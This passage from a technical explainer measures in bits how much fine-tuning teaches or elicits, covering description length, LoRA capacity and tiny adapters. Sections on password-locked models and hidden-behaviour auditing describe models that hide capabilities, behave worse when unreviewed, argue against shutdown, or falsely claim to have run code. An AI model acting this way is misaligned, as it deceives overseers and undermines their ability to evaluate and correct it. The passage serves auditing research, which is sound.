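where H(Y) is the entropy of the label and H(Y | h) is the entropy that remains once the hypothesis is known. Since H(Y | h) cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), which is at most 1 bit for a yes/no label. The claim is therefore wrong.

The paper's formal proposition doesn't support it either. The proposition assumes that exactly one hypothesis agrees with the observed label and that the m hypotheses are spread evenly over the k possible labels, with m/k predicting each. Both assumptions hold only when m/k = 1, so there must be as many labels as hypotheses. With yes/no labels, the proposition therefore applies only when there are two hypotheses, and log₂ m is 1 bit. The paper's appendix gives the example's EDL as log k bits and notes that this equals log m only when k = m.

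A single yes/no label can carry more than 1 bit if it is unexpected. Suppose the question is "Is the word koira?", and the answer is yes only for Finnish. A "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and leaves one language, so it carries 3 bits. A "no" is seven times as likely and carries only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. The accounting works even when the answer is "yes", because the surprisal of that label is also 3 bits.

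A training example can also reveal more than its label if the developer chooses the question with the answer in mind. A developer who wants Finnish and always asks about the correct Finnish word reveals the language in the question. The label count leaves out this information, along with any other information in the choice of inputs.

The limit matters most for short labels, such as multiple-choice letters, because one long demonstration could in principle distinguish among far more than eight skills.

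Even after the correction, the paper's broader point holds that one bit can greatly improve performance when the model already has the candidate skills. Suppose the starting model gives German a weight of 51% and Finnish 49%, and always outputs its most probable answer. On a test that expects Finnish, it scores 0% on words that differ between the two languages. A single Finnish example carries 1.03 bits and rules out German, which raises the score to 100%. The example also saves about 1.03 bits on each new word, or about 1,030 bits over a thousand words. It only selected the language, since the model had already learned Finnish in earlier training.

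### Between latent and absent

Specifying a skill can take anything from a fraction of a bit upwards, so "latent" and "absent" are the ends of a scale, and a single fact can lie anywhere between them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how quickly models learn the identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical abnormalities. Each identifier has seven digits, so a model that considered every digit equally likely would need about 23 bits of information to identify the right one. A model that had narrowed the possibilities to eight would need only 3 bits, even though its most probable answer might be wrong.

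The study found that the strongest predictor of fast learning was latent knowledge, meaning information in the pretrained model that its most probable answer doesn't reliably show. It treats learning a fact as a process with a rate rather than an all-or-nothing event. It suggests that latent knowledge narrows the model's search to a few probable pairings, though it didn't examine the search directly. A term that was latent in one model could be unknown in another.

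Some skills are hard to classify as present or missing because the model has all the parts but has never combined them. For example, the invented operation from the previous section defines a ⊕ b as the last digit of 3a + b. A model that can do arithmetic might consider every rule of this form, with any digits from 0 to 9 as the multipliers of a and b. There are 100 such rules, so choosing one takes about 6.6 bits. Two well-chosen examples are enough: 1 ⊕ 0 = 3 gives the first multiplier and 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 gives the second. The rule is new to the model, yet specifying it takes fewer bits than the 10 needed to name one of 1,024 familiar languages. It is unclear whether the examples taught the rule or selected it, but the bit count is the same either way.

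Reaching a higher score also takes more bits. The 4,358-bit program took Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many, to reach 78.4%. A short program brought out part of the skill, but the rest required a much longer one, at least with the methods they tried. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* likewise reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap in performance.

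Further training can change how many bits a skill takes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to get their best GSM8K score from the pretrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3. After the developers' own post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), programs longer than about 10,000 bits raised the score little further. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training examples, so some of the drop in bits may come from training on the task itself.

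Researchers disagree about whether this scale needs a threshold. Donoway and colleagues treat eliciting and teaching as two regimes with qualitatively different patterns of EDL, and *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a single program length and score that would separate the two, and instead report the whole curve of score against length.

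These positions are partly compatible. Most skills could lie near the two ends of a continuous scale, and experiments could test whether they do. But even if skills formed two well-separated groups, some cases, such as the ⊕ rule, would fall in between. A cutoff that suits one task also might not suit another, because some skills are simple enough to spell out in a few bits.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a random fraction of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from fine-tuning all of them. It then compares this ratio with the ratios for other behaviours and for control models of similar size, rather than applying a fixed cutoff. A behaviour that emerges unusually easily in the suspect model is a candidate for a hidden one. The comparison corrects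 for behaviours that any model learns easily, but it depends on the control models lacking the behaviour, which the method has to assume.

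## Experiments that compare eliciting with teaching in bits

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct experimental test of whether skills form two groups, one that takes a few bits to bring out and one that takes thousands to teach. Its abstract and lay summary give the findings in general terms, and the rough figures come from a preview in Donoway and colleagues' theoretical paper on EDL.

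### What the researchers measured

The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories is a collection of very simple synthetic children's stories, and a model that has read little else should know almost no arithmetic, so it is well suited to experiments on teaching. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned on datasets of different sizes and computed the EDL of each run. EDL is the total surprisal of the labels when the model first sees them, minus the bits the final model would still need for the same number of new examples.

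In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance when the skill was latent. This fraction can overstate the example's effect because it includes what the model could already do. Suppose a model scores 20% before fine-tuning, 45% after one example and 60% after training on the full dataset. One example brings it to 75% of its maximum, but it was already at 33% before fine-tuning. The example closed 25 of the 40 points between the model's starting score and its maximum, or 62.5% of the gap. Donoway and colleagues use this second measure, the performance gap recovered, to illustrate the two regimes.

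The claim about "a few bits" also needs care, because EDL can be small even when the example is large. Suppose a 200-token demonstration takes 100 bits to encode under the starting model, and a fresh demonstration of the same kind would take 97 bits under the final model. The EDL is 3 bits, but the data could have supplied up to 100. The gap between these two numbers is smallest for short answers that a well-trained model predicts almost perfectly, such as the result of a sum, so the claim is easiest to interpret for those answers.

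The other main result is that EDL per token falls steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a latent skill, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues report these patterns across all three model families.

Identifying a skill takes a fixed number of bits, so the bits per example fall as the dataset grows. If the first example picks one skill out of 1,024, the total stays at 10 bits however many examples follow. That is 10 bits per example for a dataset of one, 1 bit for ten and 0.1 bits for a hundred.

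### Why the curve rises when a skill has many parts

Donoway and colleagues explain the rising pattern with the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons when each packet contains one at random. The coupons are the K separate concepts in the earlier vocabulary example, where K = 2,000 words and each known word saves Δ = 20 bits. Each training example covers one concept chosen at random, and the model learns it completely the first time it sees it.

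After n examples, the chance that a given concept has not yet come up is (1 − 1/K)^n, which is close to e^(−n/K). Write u for n/K, the average number of examples per concept. During its first pass the model pays the extra Δ bits once for each concept it meets, so

extra bits paid in training = K × Δ × (1 − e^(−u))

The final model still lacks a share e^(−u) of the concepts. On n fresh examples it would therefore pay

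extra bits still needed = n × Δ × e^(−u)

The EDL is the difference between the two, because the ordinary cost of questions about known concepts appears in both terms and cancels:

EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + u) e^(−u)]

EDL per example = Δ × [1 − (1 + u) e^(−u)] ÷ u

A dataset of one example shows why the curve starts so low. The model pays 20 bits to learn its first word, but that word helps with only one fresh question in 2,000, so the EDL is 0.01 bits. With more examples the final model knows more words, and the gap between it and the model that began training widens. While n is much smaller than K, the EDL per example is about nΔ/2K, so doubling the dataset doubles it. Later, most examples repeat known words and the figure falls again. For the vocabulary, the formula gives these values:

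| Examples | Words seen | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 190 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 3,600 | 3.6 |
| 3,580 | 83% | 21,400 | 6.0 |
| 8,000 | 98% | 36,300 | 4.5 |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 40,000 | 2.0 |

EDL per example peaks where the derivative of its formula is zero. This gives e^u = 1 + u + u², whose positive solution is u ≈ 1.79. The peak is therefore at about n = 1.79K, where EDL per example equals 0.298Δ. For the vocabulary, that is 6 bits per example at 3,580 examples.

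In Donoway and colleagues' formula, the total EDL grows fastest at n = K and more slowly after that. The formula does not support their description of the total as accelerating while n approaches K ln K, roughly the number of examples needed to see every concept. With K = 2,000 words, K ln K is about 15,200 examples, and by then the EDL has reached 99.6% of its final value.

An experimenter who uses the curve as a test can miss the peak. If their smallest dataset had 4,000 examples, they would see only the falling part of the vocabulary's curve and might wrongly conclude that the model already knew the language. Avoiding this mistake requires some idea of K, the number of separate parts in the skill, which nobody knows for most real skills.

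### Other causes of the same curve

Slow learning can produce the same curve without any separate concepts. Imagine a latent skill that the model picks up gradually in one pass, with its extra loss falling as Δ × e^(−i/τ) after i examples, where τ sets the speed of learning. The average extra loss during the pass, minus the extra loss at the end, works out as

Δ × [1 − (1 + u) e^(−u)] ÷ u, with u = n/τ

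This is the coupon-collector formula with τ in place of K. If a low learning rate makes τ equal to 2,000, the curve for a latent skill is identical to the curve for 2,000 unknown words.

Training for several passes can separate the two cases. Repeating a handful of examples until the test loss stops improving would bring out a latent skill even with a small dataset, so the EDL per example would be high from the start. Repetition can't teach a model a word that the training data leaves out. Donoway and colleagues recommend training to the best achievable validation performance, with early stopping, to find the most a model can extract from a dataset, and this procedure also guards against confusing the two cases.

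Training for too many passes without early stopping creates the opposite problem. Memorization lowers the EDL most on the smallest datasets, so the EDL per example can rise with dataset size for a reason unrelated to teaching. The rise has to show up on these small datasets, which also give the noisiest measurements.

Learning the answer format can make EDL per example rise as well as fall. Donoway and colleagues say in their main text that EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and rise once it starts learning the skill. In the simplified calculation in their appendix, where the loss on format and skill falls linearly, EDL per example rises from the first example, while the model is learning both. So a rise confined to the first few examples may reflect format alone.

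A latent skill can also consist of many parts that have to be brought out one at a time. Suppose a model has narrowed each of 2,000 medical identifiers to two equally likely candidates, so each takes 1 bit to settle. If settling one doesn't help with the others, the curve has the same shape as the vocabulary's and peaks at the same 3,580 examples, but at 0.3 bits per example instead of 6. Most people would say this model already half knows the identifiers. Conversely, the invented rule for a ⊕ b was new to the model, but two well-chosen examples settle it, which leaves almost no room for a rising phase.

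The rise is therefore better evidence that a task has many independently learned parts than that those parts were new to the model. The height of the rise helps show whether they were new, because it depends on Δ, the number of bits needed for each part.

### Teaching multiplication in advance

Comparing curves from different tasks cannot show which of these causes is responsible, because a task the model knows and a task it doesn't know usually also differ in answer length, format and number of parts. The reasoning is also circular if researchers call a task "eliciting" because its curve falls and then treat the falling curve as evidence that the skill was latent.

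Donoway and colleagues dealt with this by changing what the model knew while keeping the target task the same. In their example, they first taught the model multiplication in operator notation, where a training example might read "7 × 8 = 56", and then measured EDL on the target task. The earlier training turned the target task from teaching into eliciting. The EDL curve reversed direction, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Elsewhere in the paper, "threshold" usually means the number of bits per trainable parameter beyond which methods such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning, so this factor may describe that limit and not the total EDL.

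The multiplication table illustrates how a reduction this large can happen. Suppose the target task asks for products in words, such as "seven times eight", and an untrained model needs 6 bits to learn each of the 100 products, or 600 bits in all. A model that has already learned the products in symbols only has to learn that "times" means "×". If that takes 20 bits, the total falls by a factor of 30. The model received about 600 bits in the first round of training, but they no longer count because the starting model already contains them.

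This is stronger evidence than a correlation across tasks. The test questions, their difficulty, the length of the answers and the number of products are the same with and without the first round, so none of them can explain the change in the curve. *Bits That Count* therefore claims a causal link between the patterns and the model's prior knowledge.

Some of the saving could come from practice in writing numbers and short answers, which the first round also gives the model. A control would give another copy of the model the same amount of training on addition in the same notation. If training on addition cut the bits by much less than training on multiplication did, most of the saving would have to come from knowing the products. The preview mentions no such control, though practice with the format alone would hardly explain a hundredfold drop in a task where the products make up most of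 the bits.

The experiment sets the cause and observes the effect, whereas an evaluator who receives a finished model has to infer from a falling curve whether the skill was there before fine-tuning. The intervention makes that inference more plausible, but a falling curve can also come from a new skill with few parts, or from datasets that were all larger than 1.79K.

### Models with a hidden skill

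In an older experiment, researchers didn't have to infer that the model already had a skill, because they hid one they knew it had. Greenblatt and colleagues published the experiment in 2024, before EDL existed, and counted examples instead of bits. Fabien Roger co-wrote both that paper and the theoretical paper on EDL.

The password-locked models in this experiment give strong answers only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers used 40% of the problems to train this lock, kept 30% for attempts to recover the skill without the password, and tested on another 20%. The target for recovery was the model's score with the password.

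They did this for four tasks: writing code, explaining why a piece of code was wrong, answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and solving the problems in MATH, a standard mathematics dataset that calls for worked solutions.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Demonstrations that recovered most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | often one |
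| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | one to eight |
| Explaining code errors | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | a few, but the score stayed below the target |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. In a talk about the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the authors says that eight MATH examples recovered most of the locked performance, and that MMLU needed more examples because each one gives basically one token of information.

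The number of demonstrations needed also depended on how the skill had been hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small networks of 18 million parameters that applied a chain of simple functions to four numbers. Without the password, the locked networks treated 16 of the 32 functions as doing nothing. Networks trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks that learned all the functions first and were locked afterwards. Training the lock for longer also made it harder to undo.

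On the task of explaining code errors, training on good reference explanations left the locked model well below the target, however many were used. The gap closed when the researchers instead used demonstrations written by the strong model, which they had made for this task with further preference training. They suspect that the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

On MATH, adding ten solved problems to the prompt did not improve the locked model, and neither did two common jailbreaks or paraphrases of the password. Only text very close to the real password worked. So a worked solution that unlocks the skill through fine-tuning can have no effect in a prompt, even though it contains the same bits.

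As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked model on deliberately bad demonstrations, which were answers from the weak model it was already imitating. This slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. Those answers contain no information about how to do the task well, so some of the recovery must come from training disturbing the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this explains only a small part of their results, but it is still a problem for treating the bits in a demonstration as the bits the model needed.

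### Recovering the skill from grades

An evaluator without good demonstrations may still be able to grade answers for correctness. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several ways of training on such grades, starting from the locked model's poor answers. In expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, the researchers keep the best 64 answers, and the model trains on them. They repeat this 50 times, so one run uses 32,000 graded answers. In iterated DPO (direct preference optimization), the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trains to favour the better one. Twelve rounds use 26,400 graded answers.

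Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated sometimes succeeded. Pythia 1B is very bad at MATH, so a model locked to imitate it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from, and training on grades worked less well. When the locked model had learned to output tokens from a fixed random distribution, training on discrete grades failed, as the researchers expected. Combining grades with demonstrations of middling quality often reached a high score in fewer steps than grades alone.

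A skill that one or two good demonstrations could bring out might take thousands of graded attempts. Grading might not bring it out at all, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

### How far the result carries over

Locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden skills. Half of the data used to lock them consisted of strong answers, so the strong behaviour was well practised and probably had a high prior probability even without the password. If that probability were one in ten, selecting the strong behaviour would take only about 3 bits. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point without bits, warning that real hidden skills may be less "salient" than those in their locked models. They suggest that future experiments hide behaviour that the original model produces only occasionally.

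Later work supports the finding that fine-tuning reaches skills that prompts miss. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden skills, including on a new kind of locked model. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the new model's hidden skills. They also found that combining techniques improved recovery, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it. A summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum likewise ranks fine-tuning first among the methods tested.

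Password-locked models would also be a good test of the two EDL curves. They have the skill by construction, so a rising curve would falsely indicate teaching. MMLU is the obvious task to begin with, because a rise could appear over its few hundred examples.

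## Trainable parameters as a limit on how much can be taught

The counts so far limit what fine-tuning could have taught by measuring how much the training data could supply. An evaluator can also set a limit by letting training change only a few of the model's parameters. If fine-tuning changes 13 parameters of 32 bits each, the change amounts to at most 416 bits, however long the training runs and however much data it uses. The unknown language's vocabulary takes 40,000 bits, far more than that limit. A model that could speak the language after such a small change must have known nearly all of it before.

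### What the ceiling covers

Alice can send Bob the changed numbers instead of the labels. Bob has the starting model and knows where the numbers belong, so he inserts them and has the fine-tuned model without training anything. The message takes

bits = trained parameters × bits per parameter + bits for choices Bob cannot reconstruct

Unlike the label count, this limit covers the inputs as well as the labels, because a rule stated in the prompts or a clever selection of questions can affect the final model only through the 13 trainable parameters.

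The extra choices are mostly about which parameters to train. If a random seed agreed in advance picks them, the choice adds no bits. Keeping the best of 1,024 seeds adds 10 bits. Choosing the parameters that work best can add far more, because naming 100 positions out of a billion takes about 2,500 bits, nearly as many as the 3,200 bits for their values. The learning rate adds no bits here, because Bob doesn't repeat the training and its effect is already in the values he receives. It does add bits in the label protocol. Keeping the best of several runs also adds no bits here, unless the runs trained different parameters.

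Ordinary LoRA trains too many parameters for this argument to apply. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a dimension r, called the rank. A matrix with d inputs and k outputs then needs r × (d + k) trainable parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the total for Llama 3 8B at about 3 million parameters at rank 1, the smallest setting. Even at 2 bits each, those could hold 6 million bits, three times the rough estimate for all 817 *LIMO* solutions. So LoRA may train less than 1% of a model's parameters, but that is no evidence that it only elicits skills the model already had.

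### How many bits a parameter stores in practice

A 32-bit number can in principle hold 32 bits, but trained networks store much less per parameter. The two most cited figures come from different measurements. One, about 2 bits, concerns factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) traces it to Allen-Zhu and Li, who derived it from invented facts in a fixed form. The other, about 3.6 bits, comes from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on uniformly random data. Random data has no pattern to learn, so any saving in code length must come from memorization. The total saving stopped growing once the models reached capacity.

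Both figures describe whole models. An adapter acts through a network that training leaves alone, and it might hold less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this with sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 500 bits, it has memorized 204 of them. They increased the number of sequences until the total stopped growing, and divided the largest total by the number of trainable parameters. These are their results for a small model of 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps:

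| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Trained prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Feed-forward layers process each token position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions. The adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 50% more information than the one on the attention layers, with almost the same number of parameters. On larger pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter.

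These values were still rising slowly when training stopped, and at 16,000 steps they were 14% to 34% lower than at the end. Most fine-tuning runs are far shorter than 16,000 steps, so they probably use much less of an adapter's capacity. For the 13-number update, 2 to 3.6 bits per number would give 26 to 47 bits. That is only a guess, because an average over thousands of parameters doesn't limit how much a single one can store. The safe upper limit is still the total number of bits used to store the 13 numbers.

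Tan and colleagues also found that pretraining doesn't increase an adapter's capacity to store random strings. A rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a network with random weights and 2.96 on a pretrained one, once training could adjust the overall scale of the output in both.

For real skills, the number of bits needed depends heavily on the starting model as well as the data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters normally, then compressed them to various sizes and put them back into the starting model. They measured the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss on held-out data. When they fine-tuned seven starting models on the same three datasets, the file sizes differed substantially between models, and even the ranking of the datasets by file size changed.

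Compressing a finished adapter gives a looser upper bound on how much was taught than training a small adapter does. David and colleagues compressed an adapter for Mistral 7B to about one bit per stored value and kept 86% of its gain on grade-school mathematics. For a rank-16 adapter on a model of that size, one bit per value is still tens of millions of bits.

Much of what an adapter stores may also be useless or harmful. David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions, each paired with the worked solution to a different question and then its own correct final answer. The model's GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the same adapter, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. Part of the damage came from the size of the update. When they kept only the adapter's strongest direction at full precision and scaled it down, the model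 reached most of the accuracy it had with that direction stored at one bit per value. The size of an adapter file can therefore indicate how much training stored without measuring how much of it is useful.

### Recovering a skill with a few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, studies elicitation by training only a small number of parameters. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits and 10,000 hold at most 320,000. These numbers are upper limits on what a task needs, because the parameters were chosen at random and fewer well-chosen ones might do as well.

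A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fits the relation between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. If the curve runs over the logarithm of the number of parameters n, it has the form

share of gap recovered = 1 ÷ (1 + (m ÷ n)^s)

where m is the number of parameters that recovers half and s sets the steepness. Suppose m is 100 and 10,000 parameters recover 95%, which makes s about 0.64. Then 10 parameters recover 19% and 1,000 recover 81%. Going from 10 parameters to 100 adds 31 points, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, but the next tenfold increase adds only 14.

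The study found the same kind of curve across task formats, subject areas, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models. It interprets the trained parameters as encoding access to knowledge the model already has. The low end of the curve supports this well, because a few thousand bits can't encode most broad skills. At the high end, 10,000 parameters hold 320,000 bits, eight times what the unknown language's vocabulary requires, so a 95% recovery with that many parameters rules out teaching only if the skill is large.

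TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduce in the 13-parameter paper, gives a much lower ceiling. For each weight matrix W it first computes a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest two. The update is then

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the starting model, and the small matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v. Many layers can share these numbers, so there can be as few as one trainable parameter.

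Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues stored each parameter in 16 bits, so the whole update takes 208 bits, half the limit for 32-bit parameters. That is 26 bytes, the length of "Think it through in steps." in plain text. Training went through about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have supplied up to about 90,000 bits, so the parameters set a much tighter limit.

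The size of the improvement to 91% depends on the model's starting score, for which the paper gives two figures. The text gives 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. The main results table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. In that table, the model with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8% after training on harder problems, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table takes its starting scores and full fine-tuning scores from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in how the two groups tested the model could explain part of the gap between the two starting scores, or part of the gain.

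The harder tests leave more room to improve. Training 13 parameters raised the same model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training 196 closed 87% of it. These averages also rely on the other group's starting scores, but a gain of almost ten points is harder to attribute to a difference in testing.

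Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. The bit count fits this, since 208 bits are too few to describe how to solve competition problems. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models of the same size to reach the same performance, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the skill would have been in the model before fine-tuning.

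Supervised fine-tuning did worse at this scale, scoring 83% with 13 parameters. That is a gain from a starting score of 76%, but a loss from one of 88.2%. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model has to fit every token of a demonstration but needs to learn very little from a reward. Failing to elicit a skill with a tiny adapter therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill, because the training method may need more parameters than the skill does.

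Larger models need smaller updates, even in absolute terms. With 16 parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen closed only about 29% of its gap on the six benchmarks. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern with demonstrations. Training on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. A rank-1 LoRA with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also worked on the 32-billion-parameter model. That is still nearly 10 million parameters, so the limit on teaching in that experiment must have come from the 29 traces, not the adapter.

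### EDL per trainable parameter

Donoway and colleagues divide a run's EDL, the generalizable information the model absorbed, by the number of trainable parameters. Above a certain ratio, adapters perform significantly worse than full fine-tuning on the same data. They put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for eliciting a skill and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching one. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits predict when LoRA will underperform full fine-tuning.

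An evaluator could turn this into a test by training adapters of decreasing size on the same data. Suppose the EDL is 5,000 bits. If adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once they have fewer than 100,000 parameters, the threshold is 0.05 bits per parameter, which points to eliciting. If they fall behind only below 4,000 parameters, the threshold is 1.25 bits per parameter, which points to teaching. A threshold between 0.1 and 1 would fall outside the ranges for both eliciting and teaching.

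An adapter falls behind at fewer bits per parameter when the skill is latent than when it must be taught. The teaching threshold is easy to understand as a storage limit, because it lies near the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for LoRA. The threshold for latent skills, 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, is too low for the adapter to be full. The adapter more likely falls behind because a few parameters can push the model in only a few directions, and perhaps none of these leads to the skill. If selecting a skill takes 3 bits, an adapter needs about 30 to 300 parameters at these thresholds, which roughly agrees with the 10 to 100 random parameters that recovered up to half of the gap in the NeurIPS study. Donoway and colleagues call the thresholds empirical observations and leave the theory behind them open.

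Their multiplication experiment supports the link to prior knowledge. The tenfold to hundredfold drop in "information thresholds" very probably refers to this limit, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the same intervention as shifting capacity thresholds. The size of the drop also matches the gap between 1 bit per parameter and the eliciting range. But the ranges come from supervised fine-tuning on the tasks and models they tested, and the EDL in the numerator depends on the learning rate, so an evaluator who applied the thresholds to a different procedure could misclassify a skill near the boundary.

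### Searching for hidden behaviours

Small parameter budgets may also reveal what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Boyd Kane, Jo Jiao and colleagues look for behaviour that a model shows only in circumstances an auditor might not think to test. They train a random subset of an adapter's parameters on examples of that behaviour.

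The first experiment used models built with known hidden behaviour. Five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the responses. One praised flawed reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one argued against its own shutdown, one recommended harmful quick fixes and one stopped before finishing its tasks. Five control versions always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses per model for each attack, did not distinguish the two groups. The groups did differ when trained on 450 examples of the behaviour without the system prompt that triggered it.

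The later experiments used models built by other people. These came from AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to admit. The training examples were related to each model's hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For example, a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism of AI legislation was trained on examples that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment.

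| Model tested | Hidden behaviour | Comparison | Share of adapter parameters that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | misbehaviour when nobody reviews responses | versions without it | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for unfinished tasks |
| Seven AuditBench models | various, such as inventing citations | unmodified Qwen3-14B | clearest at 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | apparent distress after several exchanges | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
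| Gemma 3 27B | the same | answering in Greek, mentioning birds constantly | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | claiming to have run code | angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5–10% |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row. Outside researchers had already run a large automated search over prompts and found that this Qwen model sometimes claims to have executed code it never ran. They found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter, the score for fabricated execution reached 0.64 of its value under full adapter training, and the scores for the two control behaviours were 0.00.

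When the whole adapter can be trained, the model learns all three behaviours and their scores no longer differ. With too few trainable parameters, it learns none of them. The useful range lies between these extremes and varies, even for the same model and behaviour. Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter to show its full distress in one experiment and about 5% in another. An auditor would therefore have to try several shares of the adapter, and if the largest difference counts as the result, some difference may appear by chance.

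A rank-16 adapter, the kind used for the AuditBench models, has nearly 50 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, so even 5% of it could store several million bits, which is ample for teaching a model to write angrily. The method therefore doesn't work by capping the number of bits. The models must differ in how quickly a restricted update can reach the behaviour, since training lasts only about 100 steps. Kane and colleagues say they aim to tell apart behaviours that a model is capable of but shows at different rates. A low count of trained parameters is evidence that the behaviour was easy to reach, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that 208 bits does.

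Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other auditing tools in a realistic audit, and they give no rates of false alarms or missed behaviours. They also made the task easier by testing the AuditBench models that showed their hidden behaviour most clearly. An auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance to write examples of it, and a positive result doesn't show which prompts trigger it. The prompt search that caught Qwen inventing code runs did find such prompts, but it took much more computation.

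## How many bits a reinforcement learning episode conveys

Most reinforcement learning runs change far more than 13 parameters, so the parameter limit is usually too loose to be useful. The feedback gives a tighter limit, because the developer supplies only rewards, not whole responses.

### What a pass-or-fail reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average surprisal of its reward is the binary entropy:

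H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

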